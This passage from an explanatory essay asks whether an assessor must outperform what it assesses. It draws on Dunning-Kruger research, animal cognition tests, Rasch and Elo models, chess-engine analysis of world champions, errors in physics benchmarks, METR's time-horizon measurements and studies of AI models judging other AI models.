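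On a single short test, though, luck can easily reverse the order at the top. Our marker gives full marks only to a paper with the same answers as the marker's own, including the mistakes, so a student with 18 right answers will get 15 and beat the perfect paper if both of that student's mistakes happen to match the marker's.

Averaging many markers' judgements fixes the problem if they make different mistakes. When 65% of markers choose the right answer to each question and the rest are scattered among four wrong ones, the most popular answer will nearly always be right. But if most people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, most markers will mark Canberra wrong, and adding more markers will only make the verdict look more certain. Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, similarly warns organisations that the "wisdom of crowds" can mislead them when too few people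 recognise the best idea.

Dunning's favourite example of unrecognised genius is Alfred Hitchcock's *Vertigo*, which got mixed reviews on release but topped a British Film Institute poll half a century later. This example is less convincing than the logic test because there was no equivalent of an eclipse observation to show that the first reviewers were wrong. Later critics may have seen something the reviewers couldn't, or they may just have had different tastes.

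### Is the Dunning-Kruger effect real?

Kruger and Dunning are best known for the related finding that people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves the most. Several critics argue that this is at least partly a statistical artefact.

If everybody guesses that they did better than 65% of people, the bottom quarter will overestimate their rank by 52.5 percentile points on average, since their true average is the 12.5th percentile. The top quarter will underestimate theirs by 22.5 points. A graph of these guesses looks much like Kruger and Dunning's, even though low scorers here know no less about themselves than high scorers do. The same pattern appeared in a simulation that randomly assigned test scores and self-ratings to 1,154 fictional people (Fortune, 2023).

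Comparing ranks instead of scores also makes the difference between weak and strong students' errors look larger. Fortune reports that on one 20-question logic test, the bottom quarter got about 10 right and the top quarter about 17, while both groups guessed about 14, so the bottom quarter guessed about 4 too many and the top quarter about 3 too few. But Scientific American points out that when students estimate their rank, a guess at the 62nd percentile gives the bottom quarter an error of 49.5 percentile points.

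The artefact may not fully explain the effect. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of chess players designed to meet such criticisms. The players knew their official ratings and understood what they meant, but the effect still appeared.

This dispute matters less for the assessor claim, because the critics' arithmetic is about people's estimates of themselves. When Kruger and Dunning's students marked five papers, the researchers compared the marks with the writers' true scores, so the artefact doesn't explain why the stronger students marked more accurately.

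### Are intelligent people better judges of intelligence?

Grammar and logic tests have right answers that a marker can know. Researchers have also studied how well people judge intelligence itself, using much less information. *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment by Christoph Heine and colleagues in Germany. They showed 198 people 50 one-minute videos of strangers doing things like reading a weather report aloud or explaining the word "symmetry". The judges rated each stranger's intelligence on a five-point scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with the strangers' intelligence test scores.

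More intelligent judges were more accurate, but the relationship was weak. RiotIQ's *The good judge of intelligence*, a discussion on the forum of a company that sells IQ tests, reports a correlation of about 0.21 between a judge's intelligence and accuracy. At that level, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen judges would be the more accurate about 57% of the time. Being good at reading emotions helped about as much. The best judges paid attention to how clearly people spoke and to what they said. Judges' gender and empathy made no difference.

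Most of the judges were students, many of them studying psychology, so a more varied group might give a different result. But on this evidence, a judge's intelligence is one modest advantage among several. To test the assessor claim directly, researchers would have to check whether each judge is less accurate when judging people more intelligent than themselves.

People do even worse with faces alone. In *Detection of Psychopathic Traits in Emotional Faces*, 89 people rated the intelligence of 30 people from their faces. The average correlation with test scores was 0.13, ranging from 0.46 for the best judge to −0.44 for the worst, who tended to rate lower scorers as more intelligent. Knowing the person helps to a limited extent. *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence* cites a study in which measured intelligence had a correlation of 0.29 with acquaintances' ratings and 0.32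 with people's ratings of themselves.

All these studies use an intelligence test as the standard, so they can't show that the test is right and the judges wrong when the two disagree. But any clerk with an answer key can score the test exactly, while even a very intelligent friend can only estimate the score from an impression.

### Leaders who are too far ahead

Recognising someone's ability is different from valuing what they do. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer from Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) studied 379 middle managers in multinational companies. The managers took a short intelligence test, and people who worked with them rated their leadership. Ratings rose with the manager's intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell.

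Dean Simonton had predicted a peak like this in 1985. He reasoned that a more intelligent leader finds better solutions but is harder for the group to understand, and calculated that the best level of intelligence for a leader would be about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average. In a group as varied as the general population, that is 18 IQ points.

The result suggests that a group may undervalue someone far ahead of it, as we would expect if the assessor claim were true. But the low ratings may have been accurate, because explaining a plan to colleagues is part of a leader's job and very intelligent managers may have done it less well. The researchers didn't check the ratings against how well the teams performed. The ratings were also of leadership, so colleagues who gave a manager low ratings may still have recognised how intelligent that manager was.

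### Tests that didn't suit the animal

Greater intelligence is not enough to make a good assessor, since people have often misjudged the intelligence of other animals. In *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart Animals Are?* (2016), the primatologist Frans de Waal describes how scientists long considered gibbons less intelligent than other apes because gibbons failed tests that involved picking up or pulling objects to get food. The objects lay on a flat surface, and gibbons have long, hook-like hands that are excellent for swinging through trees but very bad for picking things up off a floor. In the 1960s Benjamin Beck raised the strings that the gibbons had to pull to about shoulder height, and they solved the problem as well as other apes.

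Elephants had similar trouble with mirrors. In one common test, researchers mark an animal's head where it can see the mark only in a mirror, and watch whether it touches the mark on its own body. Elephants failed an early version in which the mirror was far smaller than them and stood on the ground outside their enclosure, so they probably saw little more than legs and bars. In 2006 Joshua Plotnik, de Waal and Diana Reiss reported a new test at the Bronx Zoo with a mirror about two and a half metres square, which the elephants could touch and look behind. One of the three elephants, Happy, repeatedly touched the mark on her head with her trunk.

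In both cases the researchers were more intelligent than the animals by any ordinary standard, and still mistook a failure for a lack of ability. This doesn't refute the assessor claim, which says that greater capacity is necessary, not that it is sufficient. But it makes the claim less useful, because an assessor who met the requirement could still get the wrong answer. To correct the tests, researchers had to learn about gibbons' hands and what an elephant can see from behind bars. Their intelligence presumably helped them learn this, but earlier researchers' intelligence hadn't been enough for them to notice that they lacked this knowledge.

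The choice of task can unintentionally favour the assessor's own species. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* notes that tests for animals often draw on human strengths such as hand-eye coordination. An assessor who finds a task easy may not notice how many separate abilities it requires, much as Kruger and Dunning's best students didn't realise how hard their classmates found the grammar test.

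People also make the opposite mistake of overrating animals that surprise them. In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam give the example of California ground squirrels, which chew shed rattlesnake skin and rub it on themselves to disguise their scent. The same squirrels freeze in front of cars, because predators notice movement and keeping still usually protects them. Both habits may be equally inflexible, but people call only the first one intelligent. Desmond and Haslam conclude that intelligence exists only relative to human expectations. The example doesn't require that conclusion, since researchers could change the smell or the danger and see whether the squirrels adapt.

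Desmond and Haslam also warn against inferring one ability from another. A child who can use tools skilfully can usually also count and plan ahead, because these abilities develop together in children. A sea otter that opens shellfish with a stone may be able to do neither. To find out whether the otter can count, an assessor has to test its counting in a way that suits an otter.

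## How is ability measured above the level of the people who write the test?

The gibbons and elephants failed tests that didn't suit them. A test can also fail to measure ability because everybody who takes it does well. If two students get full marks, their teacher can't tell from the test which is better. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect.

A simple model from educational testing, which bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, shows how quickly the loss sets in. It puts people and questions on one scale, so that each person has an ability and each question a difficulty. The probability of a right answer is

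P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. Someone three units higher will be right about 95% of the time, and someone five units higher about 99.3%.

Imagine a test of 100 questions of the same difficulty. The tester works backwards from the number of right answers to the person's ability, and the standard error is the typical size of the mistake in that estimate. In this model it is 1/√(100 × P × (1 − P)):

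| Ability minus difficulty | Expected right answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 95.3 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 1.23 |

The estimate gets worse because a tester learns little from an answer they could have predicted. Someone five units above the questions will get all 100 right about half the time, and someone seven units above will do so about 91% of the time, so a perfect score could easily come from either. As in the echo test, a perfect score sets only a lower limit on ability. Someone less than 3.5 units above the questions would get all 100 right less than one time in 20.

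Adding more easy questions helps, but very slowly. The tester needs about 3,760 of them to measure the person five units up as precisely as 100 well-matched questions would. Another approach is to compare how well two systems answer a question that both get right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that judging AI models' answers in pairs can recover some information from such questions. It first counted a question as used up when the three strongest reference models had solved it. When it required more models to have solved the question, the advantage of judging in pairs shrank.

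*SimGuide* (2026) contains a small example of a ceiling effect. It compares ways of telling an AI agent about a user's preferences, using one set of tasks and three language models. The tasks could separate the methods in all five comparisons with Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, but in only three with GPT-4o and two with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because several methods got perfect scores on most tasks.

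Rasch's formula has no term for the person who wrote the questions. If the tester replaces the easy questions with ones five units harder, the standard error falls back to 0.20, whether or not the tester could answer any of the harder ones.

### Where harder questions come from

Testers can give gifted children a harder test meant for older students. In 1972 the psychologist Julian Stanley began giving the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test, to children of about 12 to 14 who had already reached the top of the tests for their age. Their scores spread out over much of the scale. Rasch's model explains the spread. Two children with abilities of 4 and 6 would be expected to get about 98 and nearly 100 out of 100 on a test of difficulty 0, but about 27 and 73 on a test of difficulty 5.

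Stanley could do this because older students had already taken the SAT, so he knew how hard it was. There is no comparable group for a system that outperforms every adult, but its testers can get hard questions in other ways.

One way to measure ability above the test writer's own level is to start from the answer, as when someone multiplies two large prime numbers and asks for the factors. In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists collected 50 unpublished research problems and tested five AI agents on them. The only problem that none of the agents solved was written this way. It gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it, and the person who set it began with the equation.

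12 Grams of Carbon's *Measuring ASI* proposes recognising a superintelligence by its ability to write an exam that no human can pass, with answers that humans can confirm once they see them. Such an exam can be hard for reasons unrelated to the ability of the AI that wrote it. When the blogger tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model said it had thought of a 20-word sentence about AI. The first letters of the words spelled out the start of a quotation from Turing, the sentence was worth 204 points in Scrabble, and its character codes added up to 14,048. Hardly anyone could find that sentence, but the model hadn't needed to find it either, because it had written the sentence first and then counted. Other sentences might also fit. The blogger then added a rule that the AI must be able to solve its own exam without the answer key.

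Another way is to pool what many people know. Chandra and colleagues took their problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes, and doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. Many contributors altered a problem from one of their own recent papers. For example, one had published a calculation about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime, and asked for the equivalent result in four dimensions. With the old calculation to hand, he needed about a day, while the few other people with the right background would have needed several. No contributor could therefore manage the whole set, just as neither of Mahran's two listeners could hear everything the system heard, though they could test it jointly. But someone has solved each individual problem.

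Questions about the future, like the one about the eclipse in Santa Fe, don't even have that limit, but luck affects many of the answers. Suppose the best possible forecast for a certain kind of day is a 70% chance of rain, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. If we score each forecast by its squared error, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, the first forecaster averages 0.21 and the second 0.22. It would take well over 300 such days to tell them apart with reasonable confidence.

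### Rating players by their games

A tester can also do without questions and let the systems test each other. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the method that chess federations use. If a win counts as 1 point and a draw as half, a player with rating R₁ should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^−((R₁ − R₂)/400))

points per game against a player with rating R₂. A player rated 2000 should score 0.76 a game against one rated 1800, or 76 points in 100 games. If she scores only 70, her rating was too high or her opponent's too low, and the federation moves both.

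This is Rasch's curve with a different unit and an opponent in place of the question. It has the same ceiling effect. A club player rated 1500 would expect to score about one point in 100,000 games against an engine rated 3500, and one in about 316,000 against an engine rated 3700. She would lose every game she had time to play against either, so her results wouldn't show which engine is stronger. But if the engines played each other, the stronger one should score about 76 points in 100 games. Manheim points out in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that even a grandmaster playing against such programs might not be able to tell a slightly superhuman one from a vastly superhuman one, and that people rank the programs by having them play each other.

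The people who run these games don't have to play better than the engines, just as the club player can rank grandmasters by their wins. A stronger opponent automatically makes the test harder. This is good evidence against the assessor claim, but ratings describe only the gaps between players, so if every engine improved by the same amount, no rating would change. A single rating for each player also can't represent a case where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

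### A weaker program ranks the world champions

Elo ratings can't directly compare players who never met and had no opponents in common, such as Wilhelm Steinitz, the first official world champion, who died in 1900, and Vladimir Kramnik, who was born in 1975. Guid and Bratko's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* compares champions of different eras by their moves instead of their results.

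"Computer Analysis of World Chess Champions" (2006) used the chess program Crafty to score 14 champions, from Steinitz to Kramnik, on their world championship games. At each move, Crafty valued the position after the move it rated best and after the champion's move. If the values were 0.50 and 0.35 of a pawn, the champion lost 0.15 for that move. A champion's score was the average loss, so lower was better. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest score.

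Readers objected that Crafty, with a rating of no more than 2620, was weaker than many of the players it was judging. Some suspected that it would favour players of about its own strength. In 2008 Guid, Perez and Bratko therefore examined whether its answers depended on how well it played. They weakened Crafty, which normally looked 12 half-moves ahead, by limiting it to as few as two. The champions whose scores differed clearly from the others' kept their ranks even at very shallow depths. When the researchers repeated the comparison at every depth on 100 random samples of 500 positions, Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of depth and sample.

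Guid and Bratko later used three stronger programs to assess Capablanca, Max Euwe, Steinitz and a control group of more than 20,000 positions from the other champions. At every depth, every program ranked Capablanca first, followed by the control group, Euwe and Steinitz. When they used the strongest program, Rybka 3, to assess all 14 champions, the ranking was much like Crafty's. The main differences were that Bobby Fischer did considerably better and Garry Kasparov moved ahead of Anatoly Karpov, whom Crafty had ranked higher at every depth. Kasparov's and Karpov's scores were close in any case.

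This works even though the programs often give different values for the same position. For one position from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca, ten programs looking equally far ahead gave values from −0.35 to +0.20 of a pawn. That range is several times a typical champion's average loss per move, which was about an eighth of a pawn for Kasparov. But if each value is off by half a pawn in a random direction, the average over 2,500 moves will typically be off by only a hundredth of a pawn.

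Averaging doesn't remove errors that favour a particular player. Capablanca tended to play simple positions, where anyone makes fewer mistakes, and Guid and Bratko warn that his first place partly reflects this. A player far stronger than Crafty would pose a bigger problem, because the program would take off marks every time the player found something it had missed. The study shows that an assessor can rank players somewhat stronger than itself from their moves alone, provided the players differ clearly. It gives no reason to expect this to work for players a thousand points stronger.

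### Flat plates and atomic clocks

Engineers faced a similar problem when they made the first very flat metal plates, since they had no flatter plate to test them against. The English engineer Joseph Whitworth publicised a solution in 1840. You coat one plate with dye, press it against another, and scrape away the high spots where the dye comes off. Two plates can fit each other without being flat, if one is slightly hollow and the other bulges, so you use three and work on them in pairs until every pair fits.

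To see why this works, let a, b and c be how much each plate bulges, with a negative number for a hollow. Two plates fit if their numbers add up to zero. If a + b = 0 and a + c = 0, then b and c are equal. If b + c = 0 as well, all three numbers must be zero, so the plates are flat. In practice, the engineer also has to turn the plates, because twisted surfaces can fit in one position. The engineer can make three rough plates flatter than anything else in the workshop and only needs to see where the dye has gone.

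Physicists can compare the best atomic clocks in much the same way, without a better clock to check them against. They measure how much the gap between each pair of clocks fluctuates, using its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If the clocks' errors are independent, the variance of a gap is the sum of the two clocks' own variances. So if the variance is 5 for clocks A and B, 10 for A and C, and 13 for B and C, then A's own variance must be 1, B's 4 and C's 9, which makes A the steadiest.

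The engineer will notice if all three plates bulge, because they won't fit together. But comparing the three clocks can't reveal that something is making them all run fast together, because the gaps between them stay the same. AI systems that have learned from much the same text are more like the clocks, since they may share the same mistakes.

### Skill that looks like a mistake

Manheim argues that superhuman skill may go unnoticed where systems can't compete and nobody checks an objective result. In the 1970s, grandmasters could have graded chess programs by marking their moves, and the marks would have matched the programs' strength well for decades. By the late 1990s, the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the winning ones. Ten years later, their marks would have been meaningless. People noticed the change only because chess programs also win and lose games.

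Manheim applies this to medicine. Suppose a panel of doctors looks at 1,000 scans and finds cancer in 100, and 20 other patients have cancers too faint for any doctor to see. A system that agrees with the panel about every scan will score 100%, while a system that finds all 120 cancers will score 98%, because the 20 the doctors missed will count as false alarms. If researchers rank the two systems by this score, they will choose the worse one. They could discover their mistake a year or so later, when the missed cancers have grown, but only if somebody goes back to look, which Manheim thinks is unlikely.

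Treatment advice is even harder to assess. If a system recommends a drug that doctors think is harmful, they will refuse to give it, so no patient's recovery will show that the system was right. A randomised trial could settle the matter, but a hospital would probably not get permission to test advice that its own doctors considered dangerous. Manheim also gives the example of driverless cars, whose accident records show that they are safer than human drivers. Because people keep them to the speed limit, nobody learns whether they could drive safely at much higher speeds.

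This is the best practical case for the assessor claim so far, because it describes what happens when the assessors' own opinions serve as the answer key. It is weaker as a claim about what is possible, because a faint cancer, like Goldman's eclipse, eventually becomes visible to less skilled observers. The argument is most convincing when people must accept advice before they can find out whether it was good.

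### Mistakes in the answer key

Even a test with definite answers depends on its writers getting those answers right. If the answer key to a 100-question test has five errors, a perfect system will score 95. A system that scores 98 must have given at least three of the same wrong answers as the key, perhaps because it had seen the key or learned the same misconceptions. Above 95, a higher score reflects more agreement with the key's errors rather than greater ability.

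The effect is worst for the strongest systems. In Rasch's model, a system whose ability is five units above the questions' difficulty makes a real mistake on fewer than one question in 100. If the key is wrong on five questions in 100, those errors will account for nearly nine in ten of the marks the system loses. So a test with thousands of easy questions can measure such a system only if its key is almost free of errors.

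Chandra and colleagues had this difficulty with their physics problems. At first they thought that several correct answers from GPT-6 Astra, the best of their agents, were wrong. When they asked the experts who had supplied those problems to look again, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions matched Astra's answers in every case. The experts could learn from the system that their key was wrong because they could recheck a particular calculation once they had a reason to suspect it.

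A larger audit from Yale shows how much such errors can matter. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine six physics tests and then correct or remove the faulty questions. These are the average scores for three models on four of the tests:

| Test | Questions before and after | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
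| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.0% → 75.7% | 47.3% → 78.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 53.5% → 85.2% | 61.0% → 87.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 28.6% → 78.2% | 32.3% → 87.5% | 17.7% → 54.6% |
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 39.5% → 87.6% | 26.5% → 90.2% | 46.5% → 89.9% |

Some errors were in the marking rather than the answer key. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), which equals the key's √6P/18, but the marking program gave it no credit.

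Accounting for the errors moved GPT-5.6 Sol from last to first on PHYBench. On CritPt, it left the order unchanged but widened the gap between the best and worst of the three systems from about 15 percentage points to 33. A faulty test can thus hide differences between systems even when none is near full marks.

The corrected scores are probably somewhat too high. For HLE-Physics, PHYBench and two other tests, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier run, so removing faulty questions could only raise its score. They would have missed any question where the model's answer matched a wrong answer in the key. The physicists didn't select questions by the model's failures for CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, and the scores there rose just as strikingly.

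### Separating the best AI models in late 2026

Researchers call a test saturated when it can no longer separate the leading systems. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) quotes a definition by Akhtar and colleagues that requires the top models' scores to be statistically indistinguishable and to have reached a ceiling in practice.

The new physics problems could barely separate the best agents even when Chandra and colleagues had just finished them. With access to the internet, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Astra solved every problem that Opus did, plus three more. If the two were equally good, Astra would be the one to solve all three of those problems one time in eight. Without the internet, both solved 46. The test still separates weaker agents easily. With the internet, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27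 and GLM 5.3 solved 21.

METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, a scale that was meant to avoid a fixed top mark. But as Understanding AI explains, METR can place a model on this scale only if the model fails some of its tasks. In January, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The length of task that models could complete had been doubling about every four months, so the interval for Opus 4.6 covers more than a year of progress. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that it had become really hard to tell different levels of ability apart. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

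The intervals make the ranking look less certain than it was. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so if METR happened to select tasks that were too easy, every model's figure would be too high. METR noted that comparisons between models were therefore a little more precise than the individual figures, though not precise enough to show that one model was 10% ahead of another.

On 20 November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. Harder tasks had extended the scale,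 as we would expect from Rasch's model.

The scale has also become less certain because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated how errors in these times would affect the results. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower a model's result by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed would raise the results by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too short by half, a rise from 10 hours to 20 is really a rise from 20 to 40, which is still one doubling. The exception would be if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

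Equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for a machine either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied a version of the item response model to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the systems' successes and failures. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This method doesn't need human completion times, so it could also work for tasks that no person can do, as long as some systems succeed and others fail.

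It is also unclear how far the results apply outside the test. Faisal reports calculations that the investor Ramez Naam made from OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's published data on the tasks their staff actually give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the tasks were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 times higher for OpenAI and 33 times higher for Google.

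METR's update included a few tasks that depend on judgement and have no definite answer. In one, models designed a new AI evaluation for METR's researchers to mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. Opus 5.5's designs came closest. Faisal reports that METR rated them "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below" it. The Newsroom America article also reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

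The researchers could mark these designs with some confidence because they could have produced better ones themselves. If a model proposes an evaluation that is better than theirs for reasons they don't see, they may well reject it. They could run the evaluation anyway to find out whether they were wrong, but they would have to spend time and money on an idea they thought was bad.

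## How well do weaker AI judges grade stronger AI systems?

Replacing the human judge with an AI model lets researchers vary the gap between assessor and system. They can test the same system with a weak judge, an equal one and a strong one, and each judge can grade thousands of cases with no memory of earlier ones. Many developers already use models to grade other models, because human graders are slow and expensive. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), a test for such judges, starts from a version of the assessor claim: as models advance, their answers become more sophisticated and require stronger judges to evaluate.

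### Can one model pass for another?

In the Turing test, a machine succeeds if people who question it can't tell it from a person. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) extends this to any two agents that can hold a conversation. To compare models A and B, the paper uses a copy of B as the judge. Half the time the judge talks to another copy of B, and half the time to A, which is instructed to imitate B. The judge can ask anything, and then decides whether it was talking to another copy of B. If its accuracy exceeds chance by no more than a small margin, A ranks at least as high as B.

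Mitropolsky (2026) reasoned in an earlier post, *What is Intelligence?*, that if A can pass for B with B as the judge, then A can do everything B can do, "at least from B's perspective". But B may not detect every difference, as in Mahran's echo test, and A may be able to do much more than B. To find out, researchers swap the roles. If B can't pass for A, then A ranks strictly higher.

A failed imitation is weaker evidence. If B asks for a password that only copies of B know, a far more capable agent would fail simply because nobody had told it the password. The researchers therefore also ran a version in which the imitator could question a copy of B beforehand. This made Gemini 3.1 Pro's imitation of Claude Opus 4.6 almost undetectable but made some other imitations worse, apparently because the imitator exaggerated habits it had just seen.

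The main experiment used nine models and 2,160 trials. Each model received one score for how often the others mistook it for one of themselves and another for how often it judged correctly. The last column gives each model's place among the nine on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines a range of standard tests:

| Model | Fooled the judge | Judged correctly | Average | Outside rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
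| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 81.0% | 76.9% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 77.2% | 74.7% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 55.0% | 72.9% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 68.0% | 70.8% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.5% | 56.8% | 65.6% | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.5% | 57.8% | 57.1% | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 49.5% | 44.8% | 47.1% | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.5% | 51.3% | 45.4% | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 38.0% | 51.0% | 44.5% | 9 |

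The two rankings differ only in that two pairs of neighbouring models swap places. The models produced a sensible ranking without a stronger assessor or an answer key, as chess engines do when they play each other. The agreement would be more impressive if the nine models had been closer in ability, since almost any test would put Gemini above Ministral.

The result of a single comparison depended heavily on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 judged correctly 40% of the time when it had one turn to question Gemini's imitation of it, and 90% of the time when it had three or more. Gemini kept fooling Ministral 8B, the smallest model, no matter how many turns it had.

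Another small experiment used the same judge for every pair of models, so the judge was no longer always looking for copies of itself. As judges, Claude Opus and Gemini could both separate the models into levels, but DeepSeek and Qwen, which are weaker, couldn't establish any hierarchy. This is what the assessor claim predicts, although the two successful judges were ranking models that were at most slightly stronger than themselves.

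### Judges that accept or reject everyone

GPT-5.4 fits the claim less well. It was the best imitator of the nine and came second on the outside ranking, yet it judged correctly only 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. It nearly always answered that the other model was different. It correctly identified Gemini as different in 36 of 38 trials and Claude Opus in 39 of 40, but recognised its own copies in only 7 of 39. When the researchers reworded the instructions, it recognised none of 19 copies.

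Ministral erred in the opposite direction from GPT-5.4. It accepted all 25 copies of itself, but it also accepted Qwen's imitation in 23 of 25 trials. Its overall score was 51%, close to GPT-5.4's.

These habits also affect the scores of the models being judged. GPT-5.4 was the judge that rejected almost everyone, and it didn't judge itself, so unlike the other models, it never had to fool that judge. If we leave that judge out, the success rates of Gemini and Claude Opus rise from 72% or 73% to about 82%, much closer to GPT-5.4's 91%.

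Judges also relied on style. In one variation, Claude Opus had to ignore identity and style and ask at least one question of substance, such as a mathematics or coding problem. It caught Gemini in only 1 of 25 trials, down from 22 of 40, but still caught Ministral in 24 of 25. So Opus could detect a large difference in ability from the substance of the answers, but seems to have needed style to recognise a near equal. Its success against Qwen fell from 24 of 25 trials to 7 of 25, then rose to 15 of 25 when the instructions encouraged harder questions.

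Judges often accept nearly everything in ordinary grading too. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* describes an experiment at the National University of Singapore in which 14 models judged one another's feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The judges accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. Another page about the project, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, adds that models with high Elo ratings were not reliably good at catching mistakes.

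A judge that accepts most wrong answers can still rank systems correctly. Suppose it accepts 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones. A system that is right 90% of the time will score about 94%, and one that is right 60% of the time will score about 88%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 6, but the better system still scores higher. If the weaker system's mistakes are more persuasive, though, and the judge accepts 95% of them, its score rises to nearly 96%, above the better system's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) argues that comparing two models through an AI judge is generally more fragile than estimating one model's accuracy, because a correction that works for one model may not work for the other.

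### Marking questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, asked whether an AI judge can mark a question it would get wrong itself. Six models answered 200 questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance, and financial analysts marked the answers using correct solutions. The researchers then showed AI judges pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and asked which was more correct. This is how well GPT-4o agreed with the analysts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

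| | No solution provided | GPT-4o's own solution | Human-written solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Questions GPT-4o had got wrong | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o was poor at judging answers to questions it couldn't answer itself. Working out its own solution first helped a lot when that solution was right. When the solution was wrong, GPT-4o's judgements were barely better than chance, presumably because it often chose the answer that made the same mistake. When given a correct solution, it judged these questions nearly as well as the ones it could answer.

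A good answer key could also make up for a weaker judge. When the judges marked answers one at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 with human-written solutions, while GPT-4o scored 0.52 with its own solutions and 0.48 with none. Qwen was the weaker model on the finance questions, where it had answered 46% correctly and GPT-4o 68%. GPT-4o's solutions worked about as well as human-written ones once people had confirmed that they were right.

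So these judges mainly lacked knowledge of the correct answer, and once they had it, they were fairly good at comparing two answers. That supports the assessor claim when a judge has only its own knowledge, but a few pages of correct solutions can supply the missing knowledge. This doesn't help with questions that nobody can answer, because nobody can write an answer key for them.

Even without an answer key, ranking models may be easier than grading each answer. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), thirteen models graded the answers of nine others. Only the largest and best judges agreed reasonably well with people about individual answers, but smaller ones could still give a useful ranking of the nine.

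### When the judge's answers become the key

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a weak judge's ranking can also be exactly backwards. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and uses its answers as the key. Two better systems also get those 80 right. Of the other 20, system A gets 5 right and system B gets 15 right, so their true scores are 85 and 95. Because each question has only two possible answers, a system gains a mark when it repeats one of the judge's errors and loses a mark when it answers correctly where the judge was wrong. The judge therefore gives A 95 and B 85.

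The proof requires both systems to be right wherever the judge is right. If the systems made their mistakes independently of the judge, the judge's answer key would usually put them in the right order, as in the example of students marking a better student's paper. Real AI models fall between these two cases because their mistakes overlap considerably. Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama 3 70B as the key for ten leading models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Llama had answered 79% of the questions correctly, but the order of the models still changed substantially, though it didn't reverse.

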